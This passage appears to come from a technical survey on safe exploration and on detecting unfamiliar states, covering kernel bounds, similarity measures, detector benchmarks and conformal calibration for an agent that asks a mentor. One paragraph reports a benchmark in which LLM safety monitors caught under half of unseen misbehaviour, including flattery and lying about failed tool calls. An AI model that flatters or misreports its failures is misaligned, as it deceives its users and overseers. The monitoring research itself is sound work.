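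Doubling the correct norm limit more than doubled the share of runs that never started, so a designer can't just pick a very large limit. The designer also has little basis for choosing a moderate one, since *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) finds no way at present to derive a norm limit from typical engineering knowledge.

A different way of computing the band can reduce how much it widens when the assumed norm limit is set cautiously high. In one comparison from *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021), doubling the limit nearly doubled the average width of a Gaussian process band, from 1,090 to 2,158. A band computed by optimisation, using a known limit on the noise, widened only from 20.3 to 24.4.

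### Bands that stay valid with the wrong kernel

Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, proved that a squared exponential kernel with too short a length scale still gives a valid band if the norm limit holds at that shorter length scale. Shortening the length scale can increase a function's norm. With two coordinates, a length scale one quarter as long can raise the norm by a factor of up to four.

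They then tested both directions on 50 random functions, with 10,000 data sets for each. When the assumed length scale was 0.2 and the true one 0.5, the band contained the function every time. When the assumed length scale was 0.5 and the true one 0.2, the band failed more often than the allowed 1% on 6 of the 50 functions. These failures appeared with only one of the two methods used to generate test functions. Tests using only the other method, which is more common, would have missed the problem.

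Fiedler and colleagues prove that a wider band is valid for kernels that are wrong in other ways. The designers must know the largest difference between the assumed and true kernels, as well as a limit on the norm under the true kernel. The correction grows with the number of readings, and the band keeps some width even where the ordinary standard deviation is zero. The fixed distance error η has a similar effect in Algorithm 2.

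This wider band contained every function in the tests, but its average width was about 96 at the 1% level. The ordinary band would be at most about 8 wide if, as is usual, the kernel equals 1 at zero distance. A SafeOpt-style algorithm could use the wider band directly and remain safe, but it would probably never leave its starting point because the band is so wide.

### Results that protect only regret

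Other work bounds the reward a learner loses when its kernel is wrong. In *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) assume that the true function is within a fixed distance ζ of some function that fits the designers' kernel and norm limit. If ζ is known, the learner can widen its confidence band to account for it. Its regret over *T* steps is then at most the usual bound plus a term proportional to ζ*T*√γ.

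In general, no algorithm can avoid regret of order ζ*T* over *T* steps. With ζ = 0.01, that is on the order of 10,000 over a million steps, and the average regret per step never approaches zero.

Bogunovic and Krause get nearly the same bound when ζ is unknown. Their second algorithm works in rounds that double in length. In each round, it tests the options it is most uncertain about, then discards those that look clearly worse than the rest. It may discard the best option, but it always keeps one that is nearly as good. The designers still need a kernel and a norm limit. The method does not prevent unsafe tests, and because it favors uncertain options, a robot that followed it would seek out the least familiar floor.

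*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause, 2019) removes the need to know the length scale and the norm limit. Its algorithm starts with a guess for each, then gradually shortens the length scale and raises the norm limit. Eventually the space of candidate functions includes the true one, and the confidence band is valid from then on. If both change slowly enough, the average regret still approaches zero.

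Before that point the band may be wrong. Suppose the algorithm divides its initial length scale by the logarithm of the number of steps. If the initial length scale is 4 times too long, correcting it takes about 55 steps. If it is 10 times too long, correcting it takes about 22,000. In ordinary optimisation, the error reduces reward by a limited amount per step. But a robot that used the same band to decide where the floor is safe could fall down the stairs long before the band became valid.

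Berkenkamp and colleagues also show why estimating the length scale from data can fail. Their example is a function that is almost straight except for one bump. A Gaussian process with this type of kernel models the function as varying at a similar rate everywhere, so readings from the straight part make the estimated length scale too long, and the band misses the bump. A robot that has measured only a gently sloping carpet could similarly misjudge a waxed patch further on.

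### Estimating the constants safely

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) estimate the norm from data and still prove safety. After each reading, their algorithm generates many random functions that fit all the readings so far, calculates the norm of each, and sets a norm limit near the top of this range. A neural network adds an estimate that can only raise the limit, and the proof doesn't rely on that estimate.

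With confidence 1 − κ, the norm limit is high enough with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is here a chosen failure rate. With the same confidence, every test is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). If both κ and γ are 1%, the algorithm needs about 660 random functions.

The proof assumes that the norm of the true function is a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. This replaces an unknown number with a condition that is also hard to check. The designers choose the kernel and the range of the random weights, and a corridor with a single sharp bump may be far rougher than the functions usually generated. Tokmak and colleagues report better safety and performance than SafeOpt in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, but such tests can't show that the assumption holds for a new system.

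Fiedler, Menn and their co-authors take the norm out of the safety test altogether. Their algorithm, LoSBO, certifies a point if

(latest reading) − *E* − *L* · (distance) ≥ *h*,

where *E* is the largest possible measurement error. The proof takes two lines. The true value at the measured point is at least the reading minus *E*, and it can fall by at most *L* times the distance on the way to the new point. The Gaussian process only chooses which certified point to test next, so a wrong kernel can waste tests but cannot make them unsafe.

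In the experiments in the table above, LoSBO made no unsafe tests, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%. But it received a Lipschitz constant computed from the true function, plus a 10% margin. A constant that is too small would remove the guarantee, as in the corridor example. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can judge a maximum slope more easily than a norm. They reject estimating the slope from data when no failure is acceptable, because the tests that supply the data must already be safe. They have no proof that LoSBO always explores as far as it safely could.

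### What carries over to an agent with a mentor

All these algorithms observe numerical values, usually with noise, whereas Algorithm 2 observes only states and the mentor's actions. If the mentor drives on over tile but turns back at polished stone, the agent learns that the right action is different on stone, but not how dangerous it would have been to drive on. The agent therefore cannot estimate *L* or a norm from its experience, and the method of Tokmak and colleagues has no direct counterpart for Algorithm 2.

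Algorithm 2 depends less on these estimates than SafeOpt does because it never uses *L*. SafeOpt needs a value for *L* to determine whether a particular point is above a fixed threshold.

The asymmetry between the two kinds of error also holds for Algorithm 2. Overestimating distance is safe, just as a length scale that is too short is safe for SafeOpt as long as the norm limit still holds. Excessive caution does much less harm with a mentor, however. An overcautious SafeOpt may never leave its starting point, because it can learn about the next floor only by going there, while an overcautious delivery robot can ask its mentor. Designers who have a mentor can therefore use a more pessimistic similarity measure than the SafeOpt results suggest, provided that it overstates distances by much less than the familiarity threshold.

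Berkenkamp and colleagues' bump illustrates a risk for any agent that learns its similarity measure from familiar states, because those states may contain no evidence about a feature that matters only elsewhere. If gloss has never affected the mentor's choices on carpet and tile, a learned measure may give it almost no weight, and polished stone will then look familiar to the agent.

Like LoSBO, Algorithm 2 separates roles, using a distance test to check the default algorithm's proposals. That check could fail if the test and the default algorithm rely on the same learned features, as in the example of the taxiing aircraft.

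## Choosing a similarity measure for states

Algorithm 2 leaves the choice of similarity measure to its designers, who have to decide which description of the robot's situation to compare and how to turn the comparison into a number. Either decision can make the measured distance too small or too large.

### What to compare

The most direct option is to compare raw observations, such as camera images. Straight-line distance gives every pixel equal weight, so it depends on how much of the image changes, whether or not the change matters. Suppose the delivery robot's camera produces 64 × 64 grey pixels with values between 0 and 1. If sunlight brightens every pixel by 0.1, the distance between the old and new images is 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. If a small puddle changes a 4 × 4 patch of pixels by 0.5, the distance is only 0.5 × √16 = 2. Any threshold low enough to catch the puddle would also make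 the sunlight trigger a false alarm. Plaut gives a similar explanation for why several standard detectors did poorly in the video game CoinRun, where only the position of a small coin changed.

Designers can instead pick a few features by hand, such as roughness and gloss, so that sunlight on the walls has no effect on the distance. But the distance then understates any change those features leave out, like the film of wax that altered neither reading. Including every available reading as a precaution makes the distance overstate changes that don't matter. If the robot also records its battery charge, two visits to the same carpet at 90% and 20% charge are 0.7 apart, and the robot asks for help on a floor it knows well. Each extra coordinate also raises *n*, which weakens the guarantee.

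Neural networks learn their own features. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and designers can measure the distance between the lists for two states. A network that chooses the robot's actions tends to keep only the information that affects its choices, which removes many false alarms. But this measure can also miss unfamiliar states, because two states that produce the same list are at distance 0, however much they differ in other ways.

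Comparing transitions can reveal dangers that comparing states alone would miss. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the state that follows, so comparing transitions can show that familiar actions have started to have new effects. On waxed stone, for example, the robot's readings are the same as on dry stone, but it slides further than expected when it brakes. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that a detector should recognise such changes as well as states that the agent rarely met in training.

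The drawback of a transition measure is that the agent learns the next state only after it has acted, so the measure can't prevent the first bad action. It helps when danger builds up over several steps, as when the robot slips a little well before it reaches the stairwell. It is useless at a Heaven or Hell junction, where the first wrong move is final. Because Algorithm 2 needs a distance before the robot moves, a transition measure can only supplement the distance test.

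### How to compute the distance

The proofs behind Algorithm 2 use the Euclidean distance to the nearest stored state with the same action. This distance treats coordinates as unrelated and weights them equally, so recording the robot's position in centimetres instead of metres can make position outweigh all the other coordinates.

The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for differences in spread and for correlations. It measures how far a state lies from the average familiar state *s̄*:

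√((*s* − *s̄*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − *s̄*)).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Suppose roughness and gloss both have a standard deviation of 0.2 across familiar floors, with a correlation of −0.9 because rough floors tend to be dull. A floor that is one standard deviation rougher and one standard deviation duller than average has a Mahalanobis distance of about 1.0 from the average. A floor that is one standard deviation rougher and one standard deviation glossier has a distance of about 4.5. The Euclidean distance from the average is 0.28 for both floors.

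However, the average can be a poor reference point. If the robot has spent equal time on carpet at (0.8, 0.1) and tile at (0.3, 0.4), the average reading is (0.55, 0.25). A new floor with this reading has a Mahalanobis distance of 0, although it is 0.29 from both known floors. So the Mahalanobis distance understates how unfamiliar a state is when the state falls between groups of familiar ones. It overstates unfamiliarity along coordinates that happened to vary little in training, even if those coordinates don't matter. Designers can correct the first error by keeping the covariance correction but measuring to the nearest stored state instead of the average.

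One-class methods draw a boundary around the familiar states. One version finds the smallest ball that contains nearly all of them, with centre *c* and radius *R*, and scores a new state by ‖φ(*s*) − *c*‖ − *R*, where φ(*s*) is its list of features. The score doesn't depend on how the familiar states are arranged inside the ball, so an unfamiliar state in a gap between them scores too low. If a network learns the features while shrinking the ball, it may map unfamiliar states into the ball too.

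Density methods estimate how often the agent visits each region. A kernel density estimate places a small bump *K* on each of *N* familiar states *s*ᵢ and scores a new state *s* by

−log[(1/*N*) Σᵢ *K*(*s* − *s*ᵢ)].

A density score measures how rare a state is rather than how far it is from a demonstration. The robot may have a stored demonstration for a floor it has crossed once and another for a floor it has crossed 1,000 times. Both floors are at distance 0 from a demonstration, but their density scores can differ by log 1,000, or about 6.9. A density-based detector therefore flags rare states as unfamiliar too often when the mentor has already shown what to do in them.

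Designers can also train several models on different samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. If the models predict the next state from *s* and *a*, the score is the standard deviation of their predictions, averaged over the coordinates. This *ensemble disagreement* depends on the proposed action, and the robot can compute it before moving. But it doesn't detect errors that the models share. If every model has learned from carpet and tile that gloss makes no difference, they may all make the same wrong prediction about polished stone, and the measure will then under-report how unfamiliar the stone is.

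A *dynamics model* *f* predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its prediction error, ‖*s*ₜ₊₁ − *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖, can serve as a score for unfamiliarity. This score is too high where outcomes vary by chance, as in a corridor full of people, unless the model also predicts how uncertain each outcome is. It is too low when a robot enters a new place but still moves as the model predicts, as it may when it strays from an office into a chemistry laboratory.

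### Bisimulation metrics

A *bisimulation metric* ignores what states look like and counts them as similar if they lead to similar rewards, both immediately and later. Its definition is recursive:

*d*(*s*, *s′*) = max over actions *a* of [ |*R*(*s*, *a*) − *R*(*s′*, *a*)| + γ · *W*(*P*(*s*, *a*), *P*(*s′*, *a*)) ].

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for taking *a* in *s*, and *P*(*s*, *a*) is the probability distribution of the next state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later differences. *W* is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Each move counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance *d* between the two states, and *W* is the smallest possible total. Because *W* depends on *d*, *d* appears on both sides of the equation.

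For example, suppose the robot can only drive on, and there are two states, an east corridor and a west corridor. In the east it earns 0.5 per step and remains there with probability 0.8. In the west it earns 0.3 per step and moves east with probability 0.5. The rewards differ by 0.2. Turning one next-state distribution into the other means shifting a probability of 0.3 from east to west, which costs 0.3*d*. With γ = 0.9,

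*d* = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3*d*, so *d* = 0.2/0.73 ≈ 0.27.

A computer can find this value by starting with *d* = 0 and applying the formula repeatedly, which gives 0.2, 0.254, 0.269, and so on. For Heaven and Hell, the rewards differ by 1 and the robot never leaves either state, so *d* = 1 + 0.9*d*. The distance is therefore 10, even if they look identical.

If the mentor always takes the best action, a form of local generalization follows from the definition. The long-run value of any action differs by at most *d* between two states at distance *d*. An agent that copies the mentor's action from one state to the other therefore loses at most 2*d* in long-run discounted reward, by the same three steps as in the Lipschitz proof.

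Algorithm 2 also requires similar states to have similar distributions of next states, and bisimulation doesn't ensure this. For example, two junctions with equally good routes to the left and right can be at distance 0 even if the mentor turns left at one and right at the other. In that case, no value of *L* satisfies the condition.

A more practical problem is that the formula needs rewards and next-state probabilities for every action, including fatal ones, and the robot doesn't know these in an unfamiliar state.

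Learned versions train a network to produce features whose distances match a sample estimate of the formula's right-hand side. They usually consider only the actions of the agent's current policy instead of taking the maximum over all actions. Two junctions can then seem identical because the usual action is safe at both, even though another action is fatal at one. Errors also accumulate, because the network's own distances are part of its training target. If the target is wrong by up to δ, the learned distance can be wrong by up to δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.1, ten times the familiarity threshold in the million-step run. The detection benchmarks described below don't include a bisimulation metric, so they don't show how well a learned one would recognise unfamiliar states.

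Like other measures learned on carpet and tile, a measure trained on reward may give gloss no weight. If gloss affects neither reward nor movements on those floors, two carpets that differ only in gloss are at bisimulation distance 0, so a network that learns the metric accurately will ignore gloss. Polished stone then appears only 0.1 from tile, and a better sensor would not correct this.

Measures that discard features are attractive mainly because they prevent false alarms over changes in sunlight or battery charge. But we can't tell from the training data which of the discarded features will matter later. One precaution is to keep a second, cruder measure on the raw readings and have the agent ask for help if either distance is large, though this causes more false alarms.

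### Detection accuracy in reinforcement learning

Researchers usually summarise a detector's accuracy by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counted as half. Suppose three familiar states score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two unfamiliar states score 0.3 and 0.9. The unfamiliar state has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it doesn't measure how many misses or false alarms a particular threshold would cause.

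*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, with ten separately trained agents in each. The main comparison covers four faults (sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in all readings, and a stuck actuator), each at five levels of severity.

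They compared each score after a fault began with the score at the same time step in a matching run without the fault. Earlier tests often compared scores before and after the fault within one run, which can make a detector look effective just because its scores rise over time. When Mittag and colleagues applied before-and-after labels to runs with no fault, eight of the fifteen detectors still appeared to detect something.

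The table gives results for seven of the detectors. The fourth column shows the share of fault-free steps that a detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of faulty steps. The delays are for a different threshold, at which each detector flags about 5% of fault-free steps.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
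| Kernel density | States | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | States | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Autoencoder (error in reconstructing the state) | States | 0.861 | 32.9% | 30.7 |
| Ensemble disagreement | States and actions | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Prediction error of one model | Transitions | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
| PEDM (prediction error of several probabilistic models) | Transitions | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
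| ACTI | Transitions | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |

Mittag and colleagues' method, ACTI, uses a forward model to predict the next state and a backward model to infer the previous one. It compares the probabilities the two models assign to each transition, measures how far this comparison departs from its normal value at that time step, and averages the result over 20 steps. The backward model turned out to be unnecessary, since a version without it had an AUROC that did not differ significantly and raised the alarm about two steps sooner. Averaging contributed much more, adding 0.040 to the AUROC at medium severity.

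Including the action raised the AUROC only from 0.949 to 0.958. Mittag and colleagues explain that their agents nearly always take the same action in a given state, so the action adds little information. Algorithm 2 instead uses the action to check a proposal that may be wrong, a use this benchmark doesn't test.

Mahalanobis distance looks much worse in a second set of results, but these cover individual combinations of environment and fault that did not qualify for the main comparison. Its AUROC is between 0.42 and 0.60, close to guessing, in nine of the fifteen combinations, and between 0.77 and 0.91 in the other six. Some of the failures have a clear cause. When the fault delays the sensor readings by a few steps, every reading still looks normal by itself, and Mahalanobis distance scores 0.50 in a lunar lander and 0.48 in the game Breakout. Even ACTI reaches only about 0.68 there. So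 Mahalanobis distance detects displaced readings moderately well but can barely detect faults that leave individual states looking normal.

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, found that very simple features can compete with large models. For each coordinate of the state, their detector takes the last ten readings and computes two numbers. One is the mean. The other is a similarity,

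*k* = *b* · exp(−*D*/σ²),

where *D* is the sum of squared differences between the latest reading and the nine before it, and *b* and σ are constants. An *isolation forest*, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the training data, then turns the two numbers into an anomaly score. If a sensor sticks at an unfamiliar value, all ten readings agree and *k* is at its maximum, so only the mean can reveal how unfamiliar the value is.

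DEEDEE had an average AUROC of 0.82 across 24 tests with noise that persists from one step to the next. DEXTER, which computes 794 features per coordinate, averaged 0.75, and PEDM averaged 0.60. DEEDEE trained in about two seconds and DEXTER in 20 minutes. The ranking reversed for several other faults. On four of five severe faults in a simulated robot arm, PEDM had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE's was between 0.65 and 0.72. Aljaafari and colleagues compared detector scores before and after each fault within the same run, so drift may have affected some of these figures.

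The strongest evidence from a physical robot comes from *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026). Its monitor learns from simulation to reconstruct a humanoid robot's readings from its recent history. It also learns how much each reading normally varies, so a small deviation in a steady reading counts for more than the same deviation in a noisy one. In simulation, RAPT had an AUROC of 0.92 over four tasks, compared with 0.77 for the best of four alternatives. With thresholds that caused a false alarm in 0.5% of normal episodes, it caught 72% of abnormal episodes, while the best alternative caught 38%.

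RAPT raises an alarm if any single reading deviates enough or if the average deviation is large. Munn and colleagues report that scoring by the largest deviation instead of the average improved detection by 14.3%. This fits the puddle example, where a change in a few pixels barely affects an average over thousands.

On the real robot, RAPT's thresholds were set from three one-minute normal runs, and the monitor was then tested on 78 others. It caught 54 of 63 abnormal runs and raised a false alarm in one of 15 normal ones. Adding a simple check for readings outside their normal range raised the number caught to 56 without adding false alarms, though in simulation the check did add some. With only 15 normal runs, the false alarm rate could plausibly be anything from under 1% to about 32%. A run also counted as caught if the alarm came at any point, even too late to prevent a fall.

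Prashant and colleagues claim a guaranteed detection rate. They train five networks to reconstruct the next state given the current one, and the reconstruction error tends to be larger for transitions that were rare in training. The designers set the cut-off so that a chosen fraction δ of the errors on training transitions, such as 5%, falls below it. The detector flags a transition if all five errors reach the cut-off. According to the paper, it then detects unfamiliar transitions with probability 1 − δ, or 95% in this example.

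The cut-off depends only on training transitions, so this claim also requires that unfamiliar transitions produce errors at least as large as familiar ones. Even then, the guarantee is weak. With only one network, 95% of familiar transitions would also reach the cut-off. A detector that flagged 95% of all transitions at random would satisfy the same guarantee.

Using five networks reduces false alarms but also lowers the guaranteed detection rate. If the networks' errors are independent, the detector flags 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of familiar transitions, and the assumption ensures only that it flags at least 77% of unfamiliar ones. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false alarm rate.

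Their measured results are better evidence of the detector's quality. They ran 2,000 episodes in each of four simulated environments. Half of the episodes were unaltered, and the rest had random disturbances to the agent's actions or changes to physical properties such as gravity. The detector's overall AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.88, the highest of five detectors in every environment, though some of the others did better on particular kinds of change.

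Algorithm 2 needs much more than an AUROC above 0.9. Suppose a detector as accurate as ACTI could serve as the distance test in the million-step run, with its threshold set to catch 95% of unfamiliar states. If misses are independent of mistakes, a 5% miss rate adds at most 5 to the damage bound, or 0.5 if local generalization limits each loss to 0.1. False alarms on 12.8% of steps would roughly double the number of questions. The comparison is rough because many of the faults in the benchmark are mild, and missing them might do little harm.

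Distances between *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent texts' meanings, can serve as a familiarity signal for language models. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) measured how far 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones were from the average safe text. Euclidean distance separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733, and Mahalanobis distance with 0.944. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, training safety classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, including extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls. The classifiers caught 39% of this misbehaviour on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, raised the average only to 45%. The benchmark also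 includes harmless conversations in Swahili, because a familiarity measure may flag a text just for its language.

### Do detectors measure the right distance?

Plaut asks whether standard detectors in effect compute similarities in a space where local generalization holds. Some clearly compute distances. Mahalanobis distance, for instance, is ordinary distance after rescaling and rotating the coordinates, although it is measured from the average rather than from a stored state. Detectors based on density or prediction error give each state a single score without comparing it to any particular stored state. Such a score could still work in Algorithm 2 if it stayed close enough to the true distance for the proposed action.

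A high AUROC doesn't show that local generalization holds. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every distance leaves it unchanged. But local generalization may hold for the original distances and fail for the squared ones, because squaring shrinks small distances much more than large ones. The benchmarks also count a state as unfamiliar if the researchers introduced a fault, whether or not a mentor would have acted differently, so harmless sensor noise counts as much as a fatal change in grip.

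Designers can test a measure more directly with recorded demonstrations:

1. Divide the mentor's demonstrations into a stored set and a held-out set. Keep each run whole, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and would make any measure look good.
2. For each held-out state and each action, compute the measured distance to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that action.
3. Record a disagreement if the mentor took a different action in the held-out state.
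4. Group the results by distance and plot the share of disagreements in each group.

If the familiarity threshold is at least as large as the distance at which a disagreement occurs, the distance test would allow an action the mentor didn't choose. Suppose a held-out patch of polished stone is 0.05 from a stored state where the mentor turned back and 0.51 from one where the mentor drove on. If the mentor also turned back on the held-out patch, the plot gains an agreement at 0.05 and a disagreement at 0.51, as it should.

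With a good measure, the share of disagreements is near zero at small distances and stays below a straight line through the origin. The loss from a wrong action is at most 1, so the average loss at any distance can't exceed the share of disagreements there. For example, if the share is 2% at a distance of 0.05 and 4% at 0.1, the average losses are compatible with *L* = 0.4. If the mentor disagrees in 5% of cases even at distance 0, the features may lack something the mentor uses, such as the presence of wax, and lowering the threshold won't help. If the share is the same at every distance, the distance doesn't help predict what the mentor would do.

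Some disagreements are harmless, as when the mentor passes a pillar on the left one day and on the right the next. The designers can ask the mentor whether the other action would also have been safe, and count only the cases where it would have been unsafe. Rare dangers are harder to deal with, because local generalization must hold for every pair of states and the plot shows only averages. If 300 independent comparisons in a distance group contain no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

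The held-out set should also contain conditions missing from the stored set. For example, the designers could store only the demonstrations on carpet and tile and hold out all those on stone. A learned measure that ignores gloss would then place stone 0.1 from tile, and the plot would show frequent disagreement at that short distance. The network that supplies the features must also be trained without the stone demonstrations. Otherwise it could learn from them that gloss matters, and the flaw would not show up in the plot.

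## Setting the threshold for asking

Designers can rarely use the theoretical threshold, ε = *T*^(−1/(*n*+1)), unchanged. Suppose the delivery robot compares floors by 64 features from a neural network. Those features may vary in only a few independent ways, and nobody knows that number, *n*. For a million-step run, the formula gives 0.01 if *n* is 2, 0.03 if it is 3 and 0.28 if it is 10. Many detectors also return scores with errors of unknown size. Even with the right *n*, the threshold may be far too strict or too lax for one run of fixed length.

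Designers therefore usually set the threshold from data, by measuring how high the scores of familiar states normally go.

### Calibrating on familiar states

The standard method is *split conformal calibration*:

1. Collect familiar states and divide them at random into two sets.
2. Build the detector from the first set only.
3. Score every state in the second set and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
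4. For *N* scores and a false alarm rate α, take the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Ask for help whenever a new state scores above the threshold.

Algorithm 2 stores the first set of states and scores each held-out state by its distance to the nearest stored state in which the mentor took the same action. The threshold then limits how often the robot asks when its proposed action was right.

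With 999 scores and a rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest score. If a new state is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in the top 10 places, which has a 1% chance. The result depends only on ranks, so it holds for any detector, even a crude one.

The "+ 1" matters when there are few scores. With 20 scores and a rate of 5%, the rule selects the largest score, and the true rate is 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Without the "+ 1", the rule would select the 19th smallest, and the true rate would be 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects failures in robot manipulation, uses the uncorrected version and so describes its error level as approximate.

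The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the designers might have drawn. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn that this may not satisfy someone who has only one set. With 999 scores, the true rate for a particular set lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. Bates and colleagues construct a stricter guarantee that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, and at every threshold simultaneously, but the resulting detector flags fewer genuine outliers.

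### From single steps to whole episodes

The robot makes a decision on every step, so even a false-alarm rate of 1% per step adds up. Over 500 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the designers would need a rate of about 0.01% per step and nearly 10,000 calibration scores.

In practice, false alarms at different steps aren't independent. A slightly dirty camera may cause the robot to raise false alarms throughout one delivery and none in the next. Depending on how the errors cluster, a 1% false-alarm rate per step can mean anything from a 1% chance of at least one false alarm during the delivery to near certainty.

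Designers can avoid both problems by calibrating on whole episodes. They record some ordinary deliveries, keep only the highest score from each, and apply the same rule to these maxima. With 19 deliveries and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A new delivery raises a false alarm only if its maximum exceeds this threshold, which has a probability of 1 in 20. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses this construction and explains that it requires only the episodes to be interchangeable, not the steps within them.

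Nineteen deliveries is the minimum, but a set that small can be badly unrepresentative. About one such set in seven gives a true rate above 10%. With 45 deliveries and the largest maximum as the threshold, the designers can be 90% confident that the rate is at most 5%.

Episode length also matters, because a longer episode has more chances to produce a high score. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves its bound on false alarms only for new episodes up to a fixed maximum length, so a robot calibrated on five-minute deliveries has no guarantee for an hour-long one. A 5% false-alarm rate per delivery also makes at least one false alarm almost certain over 100 deliveries, though for a robot with a mentor this means only a few unnecessary questions.

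A single threshold for the whole episode can be too blunt. Scores may be low in an empty corridor and high at every doorway, and the doorways then determine the threshold everywhere. Several recent monitors use a threshold that changes over time:

threshold at time *t* = μₜ + *q*σₜ.

μₜ is the average score at time *t* in normal episodes, and σₜ measures how much scores usually vary then. The designers find the largest value of (score − μₜ)/σₜ in each calibration episode and choose *q* from these values by the same ranking rule. Suppose *q* = 3. If scores average 0.05 in the corridor with σₜ = 0.01, and 0.3 at a doorway with σₜ = 0.1, the thresholds are 0.08 and 0.6. A score of 0.2 in the corridor triggers a question, whereas a constant threshold of 0.6 would let it pass. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) computes the averages and the ranking from separate sets of episodes, which keeps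 the ranking argument valid.

Some monitors combine two scores. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the observations look unfamiliar and the robot's proposed actions are also very uncertain, because a robot can often cope with a new situation. Requiring both signals can't increase false alarms, so the 5% limit still holds. But it does increase misses, and the monitor would miss polished stone if the robot were confident that it should drive on. Chernova and Veloso's agent asked for help when either test failed. With two tests calibrated at 5% each, that rule can cause false alarms in up to 10% of episodes.

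### What the false alarm rate leaves open

This procedure does not limit how many unfamiliar states the detector misses. Even a detector that returns random numbers passes calibration. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of familiar states, that detector also flags 1% of unfamiliar ones and misses the other 99%.

The ranking argument also requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every order of the old and new scores is equally likely. Learning from a mentor violates this assumption in several ways. Each new stored answer can only shorten the distance to the nearest stored state, so scores fall in places the robot already knows. The threshold is then higher than it needs to be, and the robot asks less often than the designers intended. As the default algorithm improves, the robot may also start using corridors that were absent from calibration, where its scores are higher. If the calibration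 data come from the mentor's own driving, they leave out the awkward positions the robot gets into. The mentor's interventions also keep high scores out of the data, because they cut short the episodes in which scores would have risen furthest.

Sensor wear and changes in the building add to the drift. If the distribution of episode maxima changes by a total variation distance of 0.1, a false alarm rate of 5% can rise to 15%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* reports that scores on successful episodes looked similar on new and old tasks. That is encouraging for the robots in that paper, but the result comes from particular tasks, and the guarantee doesn't cover new ones.

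### Scoring windows of time

*CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) applies conformal calibration to short windows of consecutive readings. Its examples include a car drifting on slippery ground, where each video frame looks normal on its own, and a camera that gets stuck and repeats the same image.

The detector alters each window, for instance by reversing it, shuffling it or doubling its speed. A neural network trained on normal windows then predicts which alteration was made, and its error is the score. A stuck camera gives a high score because its identical frames look the same in reverse.

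CODiT repeats this with several randomly chosen alterations and combines the results by Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent tests. The results may not be independent, since they all come from one window. Bates and colleagues examine a related case, where many new states share one calibration set. With three times as many new states as calibration scores, a Fisher test designed for a 5% error rate has an actual rate of about 20%. CODiT's guarantee applies to each window separately and assumes that new windows are independent of the calibration windows. Overlapping windows from one drive are not independent of each other, so the problem of repeated decisions remains.

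### Adjusting to the mentor's answers

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, drop exchangeability altogether. Their method, ConformalDAgger, draws an interval around the action the robot predicts and adjusts it whenever the mentor demonstrates an action. If the mentor's action lies outside the interval, the robot widens it. Otherwise the robot narrows it slightly. The update is

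*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ + (γ/*p*)(*e* − α),

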